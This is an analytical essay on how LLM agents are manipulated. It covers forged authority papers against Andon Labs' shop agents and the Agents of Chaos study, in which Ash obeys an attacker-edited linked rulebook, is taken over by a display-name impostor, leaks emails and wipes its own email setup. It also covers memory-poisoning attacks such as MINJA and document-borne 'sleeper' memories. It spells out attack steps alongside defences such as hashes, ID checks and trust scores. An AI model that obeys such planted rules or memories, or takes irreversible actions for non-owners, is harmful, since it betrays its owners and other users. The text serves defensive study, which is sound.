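Andon Labs also uses separate monitoring agents, but they would have struggled here. To save money, they read only a short stretch of messages at a time, and Andon Labs acknowledges that they often cannot verify whether a statement is true. The $80 limit capped only the size of a single order, so twelve orders at the limit would have used up almost all of the starting balance. It also did not stop Claudius from giving away goods already in the machine.

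### Rates and causes

Trials with real customers reveal failures that few researchers would think to script and that a test using a single hostile message would miss. Long kept going for 140 messages, and a colleague extended her two-hour giveaway by making a false claim about policy. In the offices, customers copied one another's discounts.

Nobody published a count of failed attempts, so the trials don't show how often manipulation succeeds. A few striking stories could come from a handful of lapses or from hundreds. The customers were also unusual, since many worked at AI companies and enjoyed looking for weaknesses, and the reporters had been invited to look for them. Andon Labs accepts that this made the trials less realistic in return for more testing. Ordinary customers would probably try less hard, although a thief with more to gain might try harder.

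It is also hard to tell what caused the better results. Between the two phases, the model, instructions, tools, management and locations all changed, and the customers lost interest in haggling. Nobody can rerun a single shop hundreds of times, as Meincke and colleagues did with their conversations, to see which of these may have made the difference.

The effect of the forgery is uncertain because Claudius accepted the claims about the "Big Dawg" vote and company policy without any document. Perhaps Long could have removed Cash just by saying that the board had suspended it. But Cash had just overruled her earlier success, so she may have needed the papers. To find out, researchers would have to make the same claim many times to fresh copies of the agent, using either a plain message, a forged document or a genuine one. The genuine documents would test whether the agent still obeys its real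 board.

### Shop agents in 2026

An agent did reject a forged document in mid-2026. Andon Labs gave about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune access to an agent called Vendo, meant to buy essentials for people attending a conference in Arizona. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* describes Andon Labs' technology as powered by Claude. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the staff immediately tried to break Vendo. It refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana. One editor then used Claude to write a letter on fake hotel letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff and telling Vendo to treat the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too.

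Vendo's refusal is encouraging, but it may not have recognised the forgery. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, responded that he was relieved that getting illegal goods from an AI was not so easy, which suggests that the letter concerned something restricted. Claudius refused sensitive orders in early 2025 even while it was giving away tungsten cubes, so Vendo may have turned down the goods whatever the letter said. The request in Long's papers was harder to recognise as wrong, since a shop can lawfully stop charging for its snacks. Claudius also refused the PlayStation at first and gave way only later.

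Vendo also refused when a staff member asked it to shut down and hand control to a human. It should refuse that request from a customer but obey it from an owner, so the refusal alone doesn't show whether Vendo can tell them apart. Without any deception, Vendo lost track of several orders under the load of requests and recorded some items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference.

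Andon Labs also opened a full shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. It is run by an agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna has a corporate credit card, a budget of $100,000, two human employees and premises that cost $7,500 a month. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reports an early loss of about $13,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that the shop was still losing money in September.

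The mistakes in the press reports are ordinary, such as ordering too many kinds of scented candle and forgetting to schedule staff for opening day, so these losses are not evidence that customers deceived Luna. Luna told Sherwood News that it sends major decisions, including policy changes, to a board for approval. If so, anyone repeating Long's trick would have to imitate a real approval process. But this is Luna's own account, and an earlier Andon Labs agent invented an entire pricing team.

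Simulated shops could allow repeated trials that real shops cannot, and researchers published several in 2026. *AutoVend* (2026) surveys them, including RetailBench, which covers a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench, which covers up to four online stores with a shared warehouse. The benchmarks score an agent mainly on how much money the business makes over time. A model can raise that score by buying better stock and still be just as easy to fool with a forged letter. To measure resistance to forgery, a benchmark would need customers who sometimes send false documents, and a separate score for whether the agent checks those documents before acting.

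## A shared rulebook placed in an agent's memory

In February 2026 a researcher offered to help an AI agent write a set of rules for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the rules in its memory, and the researcher later changed the page behind the link. The agent followed the new rules, removing people from the server and trying to make another agent shut down. The rules, like the forged company papers in the newsroom, came from someone with no right to set them, but here the agent had helped to write them.

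The episode comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study centred on Northeastern University in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command, an email account, and access to Discord, a chat service where each community has its own "server". Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

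All six agents used OpenClaw, which puts an agent's instruction files into its context on every turn and keeps long-term memory and daily logs in other files. The agents could edit all these files, including their own operating instructions, so anyone who could persuade an agent to edit them could change how it behaved later.

OpenClaw advises against letting several people use an agent or giving untrusted people direct access to its chat channels. The researchers did both and also lifted the default limits on tools, so a more cautious set-up would probably have blocked some of what follows. They were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They describe eleven main cases and five further failed attempts, but they did not record every failure, so these numbers cannot give a failure rate.

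### The constitution

On 11 February a researcher called Negev suggested to Ash that they write a constitution, a formal set of rules for managing the Discord channel. (Shapira and colleagues use participants' first names.) Negev had no authority over Ash, which belonged to another researcher, Chris, but Ash agreed. The text went on a GitHub Gist, a web page that its creator can edit at any time. Negev kept control of the page, and Ash saved the link in its memory file.

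Negev then added "holidays" with special rules for Ash's behaviour. On the Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was to manipulate other agents into shutting down. On the Agents Holiday, it was to address different users in different styles, such as pirate slang or the voice of a film trailer. On the Agents & Humans Relay Day, agents could talk only to humans and humans only to agents, and Ash could send professional emails on request without asking permission. Shapira and colleagues think that an order presented as a holiday looks less suspicious than the same order written as a plain rule.

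The link did nothing until Negev asked Ash to read the constitution and act on it that day. In the first version of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues wrote that Ash readily complied. They corrected this in a revised web edition, which reports that Ash refused about half the time. When it refused, Negev reworded the page, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied with every holiday. The team checks the paper against the agents' logs and collects proposed corrections in its *Suggestions*, so other details may change.

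On the Security Test Day, Ash sent Flux manipulative emails (six, according to the label on the logs) to try to get it to shut down. The researchers describe these only as attempts.

Negev also added a table of banned members, with alleged reasons such as violence or privacy violations, and asked Ash to enforce the bans as the server's owner. Ash removed the people on the list, including Natalie, the study's lead author. Ash had some reason to think it was allowed to do this. Less than a week earlier, while another researcher was pressing Ash to leave, Chris had told it that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Nobody tested whether this remark influenced the bans, but other people can easily benefit from an owner's loosely worded permission.

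Finally, Ash gave the link to other agents, including Jarvis, and explained what the constitution meant. The other agents had asked about the document, but Negev had not told Ash to share it, and the constitution contained no instruction to do so.

Writing the rulebook together may have made Ash more compliant. In the Wharton experiments, models agreed to requests far more often after granting a smaller, related one, and helping to write some harmless rules is a similar first step. But the study of Ash didn't test what would happen if Negev supplied a finished rulebook, so the effect of writing it together is unknown.

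### Why a link is riskier than a copy

The page did not contain the holidays or the ban list when Ash agreed to the constitution, but it did when Ash read it later. The memory file held the same link throughout, so Chris would have seen no change if he had inspected the file. A filter that screened each new memory for hostile text would also have found nothing, because the hostile text did not exist when Ash saved the link. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

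A link also gives the attacker more tries. An attacker normally has to write to the memory successfully for each new version of the text, but Negev needed only one write and could then edit the linked page at will. If Ash had an independent 50% chance of complying with each wording, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, for three wordings and about 97% for five. The real attempts were not independent, because Negev learned from the refusals, so his chances probably improved.

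Ash sent Jarvis a link to the constitution rather than a fixed copy, so a single edit by Negev could reach every agent that read the page. The researchers do not report Jarvis acting on the constitution.

A simple defence is to save the approved text itself and never go back to the page. If other people or the agent can alter the saved copy, the software should also keep a *hash* of it, a short string calculated from the text that changes if even one letter does. The check takes three steps:

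1. The owner reads the rules and approves them.
2. The software stores the text and its hash.
3. Whenever the agent needs the rules, the software calculates the hash again. If it differs from the stored one, the software withholds the text and alerts the owner.

The hash has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. Ash could edit every file in its workspace, so Negev might have persuaded it to accept a new text and a new hash together.

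A hash shows only that a text is unchanged, so someone still has to decide whether the original rules were acceptable, and that decision belonged to Chris. Both measures are needed, a fixed text and a rule that only the owner can replace it. If Chris had approved the constitution on the first day but left the link in place, Negev could still have added the holidays to the harmless version he had approved. If the software had kept a fixed copy but let Ash approve changes, Negev could have kept sending revised copies until Ash accepted one.

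This would make some documents less useful. For example, the theatre's agent should read a supplier's current price list, not last year's copy. A workable division is to let linked pages supply facts, which the agent can check before it spends money, but not rules about what it may do. Even a page of prices can contain an instruction, though, so the model would still have to treat the page as information.

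On the study's home page, also called *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira (2026) argues that no improvement in models will stop an agent from trusting a document fetched from an address a user controls. That is probably too strong, since Ash refused about half of the time and a better model might refuse more often. But a model cannot tell from a page's text who last edited it, so a well-disguised edit could fool even a very good one. The hash check works regardless of how well the model judges the text.

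### A stranger with the owner's name

In another attack on Ash, this time without a document, a non-owner repeatedly asked for sensitive information about other users. Ash found the requests suspicious, refused to deal with the person any further and referred them to Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed the trick because a Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes.

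The non-owner next opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. It judged who was writing only by the display name and the tone of the messages. On the impostor's instructions, it began preparing to shut itself down, overwrote the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, took a new name and reassigned administrative access.

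*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (Agents of Chaos, 2026), a set of charts drawn from the logs, shows two complete rewrites of Ash's memory file during the attack, ten minutes apart. After the second, the agent was still named "Amber" and the attacker still controlled its memory. The agent got its old name back only in a separate recovery session, and the charts show no overwriting of the memory file in that session. After such an attack, restoring the whole memory from a backup would be safer than correcting the visible damage.

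The takeover also complicates the constitution case. The charts date the takeover to 11 February, the day Negev approached Ash, but the chat log is labelled 10 February. Either way, the same agent went through both attacks at about the same time, so one may have affected the other. A controlled experiment would have used a fresh copy of the agent for each attack.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID into the agent's system instructions. Ash could then have compared it with the ID of the account in the private channel. Having the software compare the IDs and give the model the result would be safer still, because the model might skip the check or an impostor might talk it out of one. The researchers call the ID a partial fix. Discord IDs don't identify anyone in email, so an agent that works in several places needs a reliable way to identify its owner in each. An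 ID also doesn't help if someone has stolen the owner's account.

After the two weeks, Natalie posed as "Chris" again. She told Ash that a man with an invented name was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Within minutes, Ash emailed its full list of contacts. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but a temporary suspension blocked the post. The ID check would have stopped this too, if Ash sent such warnings only on its owner's orders.

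### Secrets, attachments and other requests

Most of the other failures began with an ordinary message from someone other than the owner. For each failure, the last column of the table gives a restriction that would probably have prevented it.

| What the non-owner did | What happened | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Ash a secret to keep, then asked it to delete the email that contained it | Ash wiped its own email set-up, but the email stayed on the provider's server | Owner approval for anything hard to undo |
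| Told Ash that time was short and asked for a list of emails | Ash handed over details of 124 emails, then the contents of nine | Mailbox access for the owner only |
| Asked Jarvis for whole emails, not just the private details in them | Jarvis revealed a social security number that it had refused to give when asked directly | The same |
| Told Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other | They did so for at least nine days according to the paper, or about an hour according to the home page | A limit on the number of replies |
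| Asked Doug and Mira to remember every conversation, then sent about ten large attachments | The memory files kept growing and the email server stopped working | A storage limit for each sender |
| Rejected every remedy that Ash offered for having named people in public | Ash deleted the names from its memory and agreed to leave the server | Owner approval for deleting memories |

The secret and the attachments are literally gifts, and both did harm though neither contained a false statement. Ash treated the secret as something it owed to Natalie. It looked for a way to delete the email but had no tool to do so. It then described resetting the whole account as a "nuclear" option and asked her twice to confirm it. It never asked Chris, who had to reinstall the email system. Asking for confirmation is a good safeguard only if the request goes to the person who will bear the loss.

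The case of the named researchers shows how quickly an owner can end this kind of pressure. Ash had apologised, offered to remove one name and then made larger and larger concessions for over an hour. When Chris, its owner, told it to stay on the server, it agreed at once.

In Quinn's one case, the agent's answers on sensitive subjects such as Hong Kong politics repeatedly broke off with an unknown error. Nobody had manipulated the agent; Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's provider.

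Ash appears more often than the other agents partly because the researchers tested it most, in nine of the sixteen cases. The constitution and the takeover involved only Ash, and so only the model it ran on, Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude, also executed commands and transferred files for people with no connection to their owner, so their record gives no reason to assume that an agent on Claude would have rejected the constitution.

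### Attempts the agents resisted

The day before Negev's proposal, a researcher called Sam asked an agent, identified on the home page as Ash, to post an official-looking system update on Moltbook with an encoded message inside. The message instructed other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false report that their data was about to disappear. Ash decoded the message and refused to post it.

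Sam then put similar instructions in a picture of a noticeboard, typed fake commands that claimed to switch off the safety settings, and added made-up administrator tags to requests for forbidden information. Ash refused them all, including more than 14 variations of the tags, which it described as "words in angle brackets". Ash could therefore recognise a false claim to authority, even though it had taken rules from Negev's page. Sam's messages looked like attacks and asked for obvious harm from the start, whereas Negev began with a reasonable proposal and later presented harmful requests as a holiday. Shapira and colleagues concluded from the constitution case that Ash's response depended on the wording of the instructions as well as what they required.

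Flattery also failed. Natalie challenged Ash to send her an email that appeared to come from her own account, and said she believed it was even better at such things than she was. Ash replied that forging a sender's address was unethical and often illegal, and it maintained this position when she explained that the exercise was harmless and had no victim.

Aditya, the researcher who had obtained the emails of Jarvis's owner, falsely claimed that a bank account number in one of them was wrong. He asked Jarvis to change it, and Jarvis refused. The agent's machine shared storage with the email server, so Jarvis could have opened the stored emails directly, and Aditya argued that its builders must have intended this. Jarvis insisted on using only the normal email interface. This protected the stored emails, but it is weaker evidence that Jarvis would reject false information in general, because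 Jarvis objected to the way of making the change. Aditya could have asked it to note the "correct" number in its memory, which would not have required tampering with the server. That would have been much closer to the false bank account in the theatre's list of suppliers.

### An email from the "real" owner

The most instructive refusal involved two agents, Doug and Mira. On 3 February a researcher called Gabriele emailed them from his personal address, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and that the agents should stop listening to the "fake Andy" until the real one recovered the accounts.

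Both agents refused. Mira pointed out that the message was urgent, appealed to authority and asked it to distrust established contacts, all common in social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). To make sure, the agents asked Andy on Discord, and he replied that he was still their creator. Doug and Mira took his reply as proof, and one praised the other's matching conclusion as "good redundancy".

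The agents reached the right answer, but their check was worthless because a thief who had stolen Andy's Discord account would have sent the same reply. If the agents had put the chance of a theft at 10% before the reply, it would still have been 10% afterwards. Suppose they had instead phoned Andy on a number they already had, and that the real Andy would always pass the check while a thief would pass 5% of the time. A successful call would have lowered the chance of a theft to (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.6%.

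The agreement between Doug and Mira added little, because both relied on the same Discord account. Seymour Cash and Claudius had the same problem with the forged papers, although Doug and Mira's shared assumption happened to be correct.

Gabriele then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug refused these too, on the grounds that Gabriele controlled both methods and accepting them would let him decide what counted as proof. That reasoning is good, but it would leave a genuine owner who had lost his accounts with no way to regain control. Andy could have prevented this problem by agreeing on a recovery method beforehand, such as a code he kept offline. Until someone produced the code, the agents could have continued routine work and postponed any sensitive request from anyone claiming to be Andy.

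Shapira and colleagues list these cases among their failed attempts to attack the agents. On the home page, Shapira objects to the label because the agents "got it right". Both descriptions are fair, but the result should not count as evidence that Doug and Mira could detect a real theft. Gabriele's story was false, but they would probably have rejected it even if it had been true.

### A warning that one agent gave another

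On the same day, Natalie had separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Andy later reminded both agents to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Natalie was using the same approach on both of them, first talking about research and then making requests about their files. Mira asked Andy for guidance, then agreed with Doug and said it would stop granting such requests from Natalie.

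The researchers first presented this as two agents agreeing on a safer policy. In the revised edition, they add that they found no lasting record of the policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it in later sessions. Ash, however, had saved the link to Negev's rules. An agent's claim to have learned a lesson is therefore a poor guide to its later behaviour, and an owner who wants the lesson to last should check its memory files.

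Agents can learn useful things from one another. Doug also taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked through several technical problems until Mira could do it on its own machine. But Ash shared the constitution with Jarvis in much the same way, by explaining it in a message. Shapira and colleagues ask whether agents should tell their owners when they change a policy on critical behaviour, and perhaps wait for approval. Under such a rule, Andy could have confirmed Doug's warning and made sure that Mira saved it, and Chris could have read the constitution before Ash adopted it.

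## False records planted through ordinary conversation

Negev could steer Ash because Ash had saved a link to a page he controlled. An attacker using MINJA (Memory Injection Attack) instead only asks questions, worded so that the agent itself writes misleading records. The agent later reads those records when someone else asks about the same subject.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, reported that more than 95% of attempts to plant a record worked and that the agents then mishandled about 77% of later questions on the subject. The conference version, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS the same year. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, objected that these figures came from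 idealised conditions. In their test, six genuine records cut the attack's success rate from 62% to about 6%.

The two results are compatible because a planted record, such as the theatre's false bank account, does harm only if the software retrieves it. That depends mostly on how many genuine records resemble the question more closely than it does.

### How the agent comes to write a false record

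Dong and colleagues attacked agents that save the question, steps and result of each finished task as an example and tend to imitate the examples they retrieve. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot open the memory store or change other people's questions, whereas an earlier attack, *AgentPoison* (2024), assumed direct access to the store.

Suppose an agent answers questions about hospital records, and an attacker wants later questions about patient 17 to bring back the data of patient 42. The attack has three stages:

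1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient 17 and adds a plausible reason to look under patient 42. The agent accepts the reason, repeats it as the first step of its answer and looks up patient 42. The software saves the question and the steps.
2. The attacker asks again with part of the addition cut. The software retrieves the earlier record as an example, and the model fills in the missing part by imitating it. The attacker repeats this several times and cuts a little more each time.
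3. The attacker asks the question with nothing added. If the agent still looks up patient 42, its memory now holds an ordinary question with a wrong method attached.

The last record matters most because its question looks like one any user might ask. The attacker repeats these stages with other questions about patient 17, so that at least one false record is likely to resemble the next person's question.

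Some agents save a record only if the user was satisfied with the answer. This doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker is the user and can approve a wrong answer.

The attack still seems to work without the gradual shortening, though less often. When Dong and colleagues left it out in tests on three pairs of drugs, the share of attempts that planted a record fell from 93.3% to 75.6%, and the share of later questions the agent mishandled fell from 87.8% to 82.2%. A defence that only spotted a series of shrinking questions would therefore miss much of the danger.

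### Retrieval by similarity

To find similar records, the software first turns each text into a *vector*, a list of numbers. A separate model, trained for this purpose, gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The one that Dong and colleagues used for the hospital and shopping agents produces 384 numbers for each text. The usual measure of how closely two vectors agree is their cosine similarity:

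similarity(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| × |r|)

Here q is the vector of the new question and r is the vector of a saved one. The top line multiplies each number in q by the matching number in r and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. If each vector has only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a record at (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. With the same question, a record at (0.6, −0.8) would score 0.

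The software calculates this score for every saved question and fetches the *k* records with the highest scores. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, *k* was between three and five.

In an invented case, *k* is three and the memory holds five records. A doctor asks for the length of patient 17's last stay in intensive care.

| Saved question | Record | Similarity | Fetched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long was patient 17's first stay in hospital? | False: looks up patient 42 | 0.86 | Yes |
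| How long was patient 63's last stay in intensive care? | Genuine | 0.84 | Yes |
| When did patient 80 leave intensive care? | Genuine | 0.71 | Yes |
| Which drug did patient 63 last receive? | Genuine | 0.52 | No |
| How many operations took place in May? | Genuine | 0.31 | No |

The false record comes first because no other record mentions patient 17. The model's only example of how to answer a question about this patient then leads it to the wrong file.

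Now suppose staff had already asked three other questions about patient 17 and received correct answers, and the records of those exchanges score 0.93, 0.91 and 0.88. They take all three places, and the false record drops to fourth. It is still in memory, but it doesn't affect this answer. If the software fetched five records instead of three, the false one would be back in the context, along with four genuine ones.

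A single false record is retrieved whenever fewer than *k* genuine records score higher. The total size of the memory matters only if it changes that number. A thousand more records about operations would not change the result for the doctor's question, but three more about patient 17 did.

This protection can build up quickly as genuine records accumulate. For a rough calculation, suppose each genuine record about patient 17 has an independent 50% chance of outscoring the false one, and records about other patients never do. If the three highest-scoring records are selected, the false record always gets in when there are two genuine records about the patient, 34% of the time when there are six, and about 5% of the time when there are ten.

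### What the 95% and the 70% measure

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing and running database code, and they tried it on two large collections of real records, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shops on Webshop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The third, their own question-answering agent, took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The attack on this agent moved the answer four letters down the alphabet whenever a chosen word appeared in the question, so the result was always wrong.

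In each set-up they ran nine attacks, each with its own victim (a patient, drug, product or word) and its own substitute. For each attack they randomly mixed 15 attack questions with 50 genuine ones from other users, none of which mentioned the victim. They then asked 30 new questions about the victim. For MMLU they used 10 attack questions, 30 genuine ones and 10 new ones about the victim.

| Agent and data | Model | What the attack swaps | Injection success | Attack success |
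|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | One patient for another | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | One drug for another | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4 | One product for another | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4o | One product for another | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | A right answer for a wrong one | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | A right answer for a wrong one | 100% | 68.9% |

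Injection success is the share of attack questions that produced a false record. Attack success is the share of later test questions for which the agent followed the attacker's reasoning, whether or not every injection had worked. Attack success therefore covers the whole attack, from storing false records to acting on them. It applies only to questions about the victim, which would be a tiny part of a real agent's work.

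The average success rate was 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. The table shows attack success over 70% on only two of the four datasets, though Dong and colleagues write that this was true of "most datasets".

The agents mostly answered unrelated questions as accurately as before, which would make the attack hard to notice. Accuracy changed by an average of less than two percentage points for the hospital and shopping agents. On MMLU it fell by an average of ten points, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of genuine examples in the context. When the agent retrieved eight records instead of five, the drop shrank to 4.4 points. These MMLU figures are rough because each attack was tested on only ten unrelated questions, so a single wrong answer lowers accuracy by ten points.

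Dong and colleagues also varied the number of genuine records, using three of the nine victims in each collection. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9% with 25 genuine questions to 31.1% with 100. On eICU it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on Webshop with GPT-4o it barely changed. The researchers suggest that the drop was larger on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and similar even when they concern different patients. A patient's number would then be a small part of what the vector captures, so a record about the wrong patient could outscore the false one.

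The original results already suggested that genuine records could crowd out false ones, even though none of the genuine records were about the victim.

### Six genuine records

Sunil and colleagues tested what happens when some of them are. Their small study uses one pair of patients and one test question, about the length of the victim's last stay in intensive care, and repeats the attack with 50 different wordings of the attacker's added text. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

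In the first runs, the memory started empty, the attacker sent two questions with added text, and the agent fetched up to three records. The researchers then put six correct records into the memory before the attack. Four were general health questions, and two were about the victim but covered a different question. In later runs, they also let the attacker send four questions and the agent fetch more records.

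| Genuine records at the start | Records fetched | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The drop from 62% to 6% is too large to be chance. If each wording counts as an independent trial, the first figure could plausibly lie between 48% and 74%, and the second between 2% and 16%. The exact values are uncertain, though, because the paper gives the second figure as both 6% and 6.67%, and 50 trials cannot produce 6.67%. The Llama comparison is also harder to interpret, because in the runs with genuine records its memory kept filling up from one attack to the next.

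Doubling the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference.

Sunil and colleagues also report an "injection success rate", but they use the term more loosely than Dong and colleagues. For GPT-4o-mini it appears to mean how often a false record came back into the context. This was 100% with an empty memory. With six genuine records in memory, it was 26% when the agent fetched three records, 50% when it fetched five and 100% when it fetched ten. The last figure was inevitable because the memory held only ten records, six genuine and four false.

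In that case, the false records were certain to be in the context, but the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when there were no genuine records. Genuine records therefore seem to weaken the attack both by taking places that false records would otherwise have and by giving the model correct examples to imitate when both kinds are in the context.

### Why the two studies differ

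Most of Dong and colleagues' tests involved about 50 genuine questions, far more than the six that Sunil and colleagues used, so the memories they tested were mostly not close to empty. However, those memories had no genuine record about the victim.

In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) later reran MINJA on GPT-5.4-mini with about 5,800 genuine hospital records in memory, none of them about the victim. The attack still succeeded on 60.1% of test questions, though it used 90 attack questions for each victim instead of 15. This weakens Sunil and colleagues' argument that a real hospital's millions of records would make success very hard, because a new patient has no earlier records in the agent's memory, however large it is. An attacker who could choose the victim would therefore have a better chance with a person or thing that nobody had asked about before.

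The retrieval method also favoured the defenders in the January study. The agent compared texts by *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. The test question is 68 characters long, and one of the attacker's additions is about 100 even after shortening, so a saved question with that addition is about 100 edits away from the test question. Edit distance can never exceed the length of the longer text, so any genuine question under 100 characters is closer, whatever it is about. This probably explains why so few genuine records were enough to push out the false ones, and why sending more false records hardly helped the attacker. Retrieval by meaning does not penalise extra length so directly.

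Sunil and colleagues also used a weaker attack. Their two or four attack questions all contained added text, and the first question without any was the test itself. In MINJA, the attacker continues until the added text is gone and stores those clean questions too, across a range of subjects. Sunil and colleagues consider their 62% success rate similar to the earlier result, but their test question is closer to the final stage of an injection, where Dong and colleagues succeeded more than 95% of the time. The models also differed, so no single change accounts for the gap.

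Fetching more records can help or hinder the attack. In the January study, going from three records to ten let the false ones in and raised the attack's success sixfold for GPT-4o-mini. If the memory held dozens of genuine records about the victim, those would fill most of the extra places. An owner who doesn't know which situation applies could limit the risk by fetching few records and requiring them to mention the same patient as the question.

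Protection also changes with time. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a single record with one message and then asked a series of questions on its topic. The memory system fetched the record for 61.4% of first questions, but for only 35.4% on average over the first fifty, as newer exchanges on the same topic accumulated. In a MINJA attack, the rate could instead rise. If an agent saves everything, each innocent user's question about patient 17 that it answers from patient 42's file adds another false record. Whether genuine or false records build up faster may then depend on the first few answers.

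### Shared and private memory

All of this assumes that one person's questions can affect another person's answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that MINJA needs either a memory that users share or a way to impersonate the victim. If each user's memory is private and the attacker can't impersonate the victim, the false record can be retrieved only in the attacker's own conversations, however few genuine records there are.

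Impersonating another user is sometimes easy. One non-owner did it by using Chris's display name. The software should therefore attach each record to a permanent account and filter by account before it calculates similarity scores. False statements can still enter a private memory through documents and web pages that the user asks the agent to read.

Sharing a memory has advantages that might appeal to hospitals. Sunil and colleagues point out that doctors and nurses ask related questions, so an example from one can help the others. With private memories, a new nurse would start with no examples. Each memory would also hold fewer genuine records to outrank a false one that got in by another route.

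A compromise would be to share methods but not patient details. The software could blank out patient numbers before adding an example to the shared store, and the example would still show how to calculate the length of a stay. This would remove the false link between patients 17 and 42. A wrong method, such as one that counted the day of discharge twice, could still spread, so somebody would have to review the shared examples. Neither research group tested such a scheme.

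### What the defences cost

Sunil and colleagues tested a defence for shared memories. A guard model first checks the question and the answer. A second layer then gives each possible new record a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether the answer is right, whether the code is safe and whether the text contains phrases typical of an attack. Records with low scores never enter the memory. The scores of saved records fall with age, and the software ignores records whose scores drop too low.

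They sent 101 attack questions through this system twice, using a different model each time as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 possible records reached the second layer, and it rejected all of them, including the harmless ones. This kept out every false record but left the agent with no memory to learn from.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the layer evaluated 151 records and saved 82. Of those, 54 were hostile, so about two-thirds of the resulting memory was false. The model gave all 82 the maximum score of 1.0 because their text was plausible, so no stricter threshold could have separated the hostile records from the rest.

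The researchers didn't measure how much worse the defended agents became at ordinary questions, so the defence's full drawbacks are unknown. It also requires extra model calls and, if the owner wants a stronger check, time to run each piece of code again. The test may also overstate how well the defence works, because part of the trust score came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one in the dataset, which a working hospital would not have in advance.

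A filter that rejects too much also keeps out correct records, which the attack experiments showed protect an agent. An agent that saves none of them is in the same position as the agents with empty memories, and if a false record gets past the filter, no correct record will outrank it. Lowering trust in records as they age has a similar effect, because it favours a newly planted false record over older, correct ones.

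A narrower check looks more promising for patient records. In Dong and colleagues' published example, the question names one patient and the agent's code looks up another. Ordinary software can compare the two patient numbers before the code runs, without judging how trustworthy any text sounds. If the numbers differ, the software can check whether the two files really have been merged by looking in the hospital's register, which nobody can change by chatting to the agent. Sunil and colleagues propose such a check as future work. It would be harder to build for a shopping agent, which often has good reasons to suggest a different product from the one the customer named.

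## False memories planted through documents and web pages

Giving each user a private memory keeps a MINJA attacker's records away from other users, but it doesn't help when users bring in the false record themselves. This can happen when a user asks an assistant to summarise a report or explain a web page that contains a passage aimed at the assistant, and the assistant then saves a false statement about the user. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this sleeper memory poisoning and tests it on six leading models. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. In related agent tasks with the false memory in their context, the models did what the attacker wanted 60% to 89% of the time.

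### What the attacker controls

The attacker controls only the document. They cannot see the model's instructions or the user's stored memories, and they take no part in the later conversation. The text they add consists of the false memory and a wrapper that gets the assistant to save it. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for one wrapper that would work with any document and any false memory. One model proposed wrappers, a smaller model was the test target, and a critic explained each failure so the next attempt could avoid it. Two Claude models then helped pick the best of 30 candidates. None of the models used in this search was among the six tested afterwards, so an attacker would not need to test wrappers on the assistant they meant to deceive.

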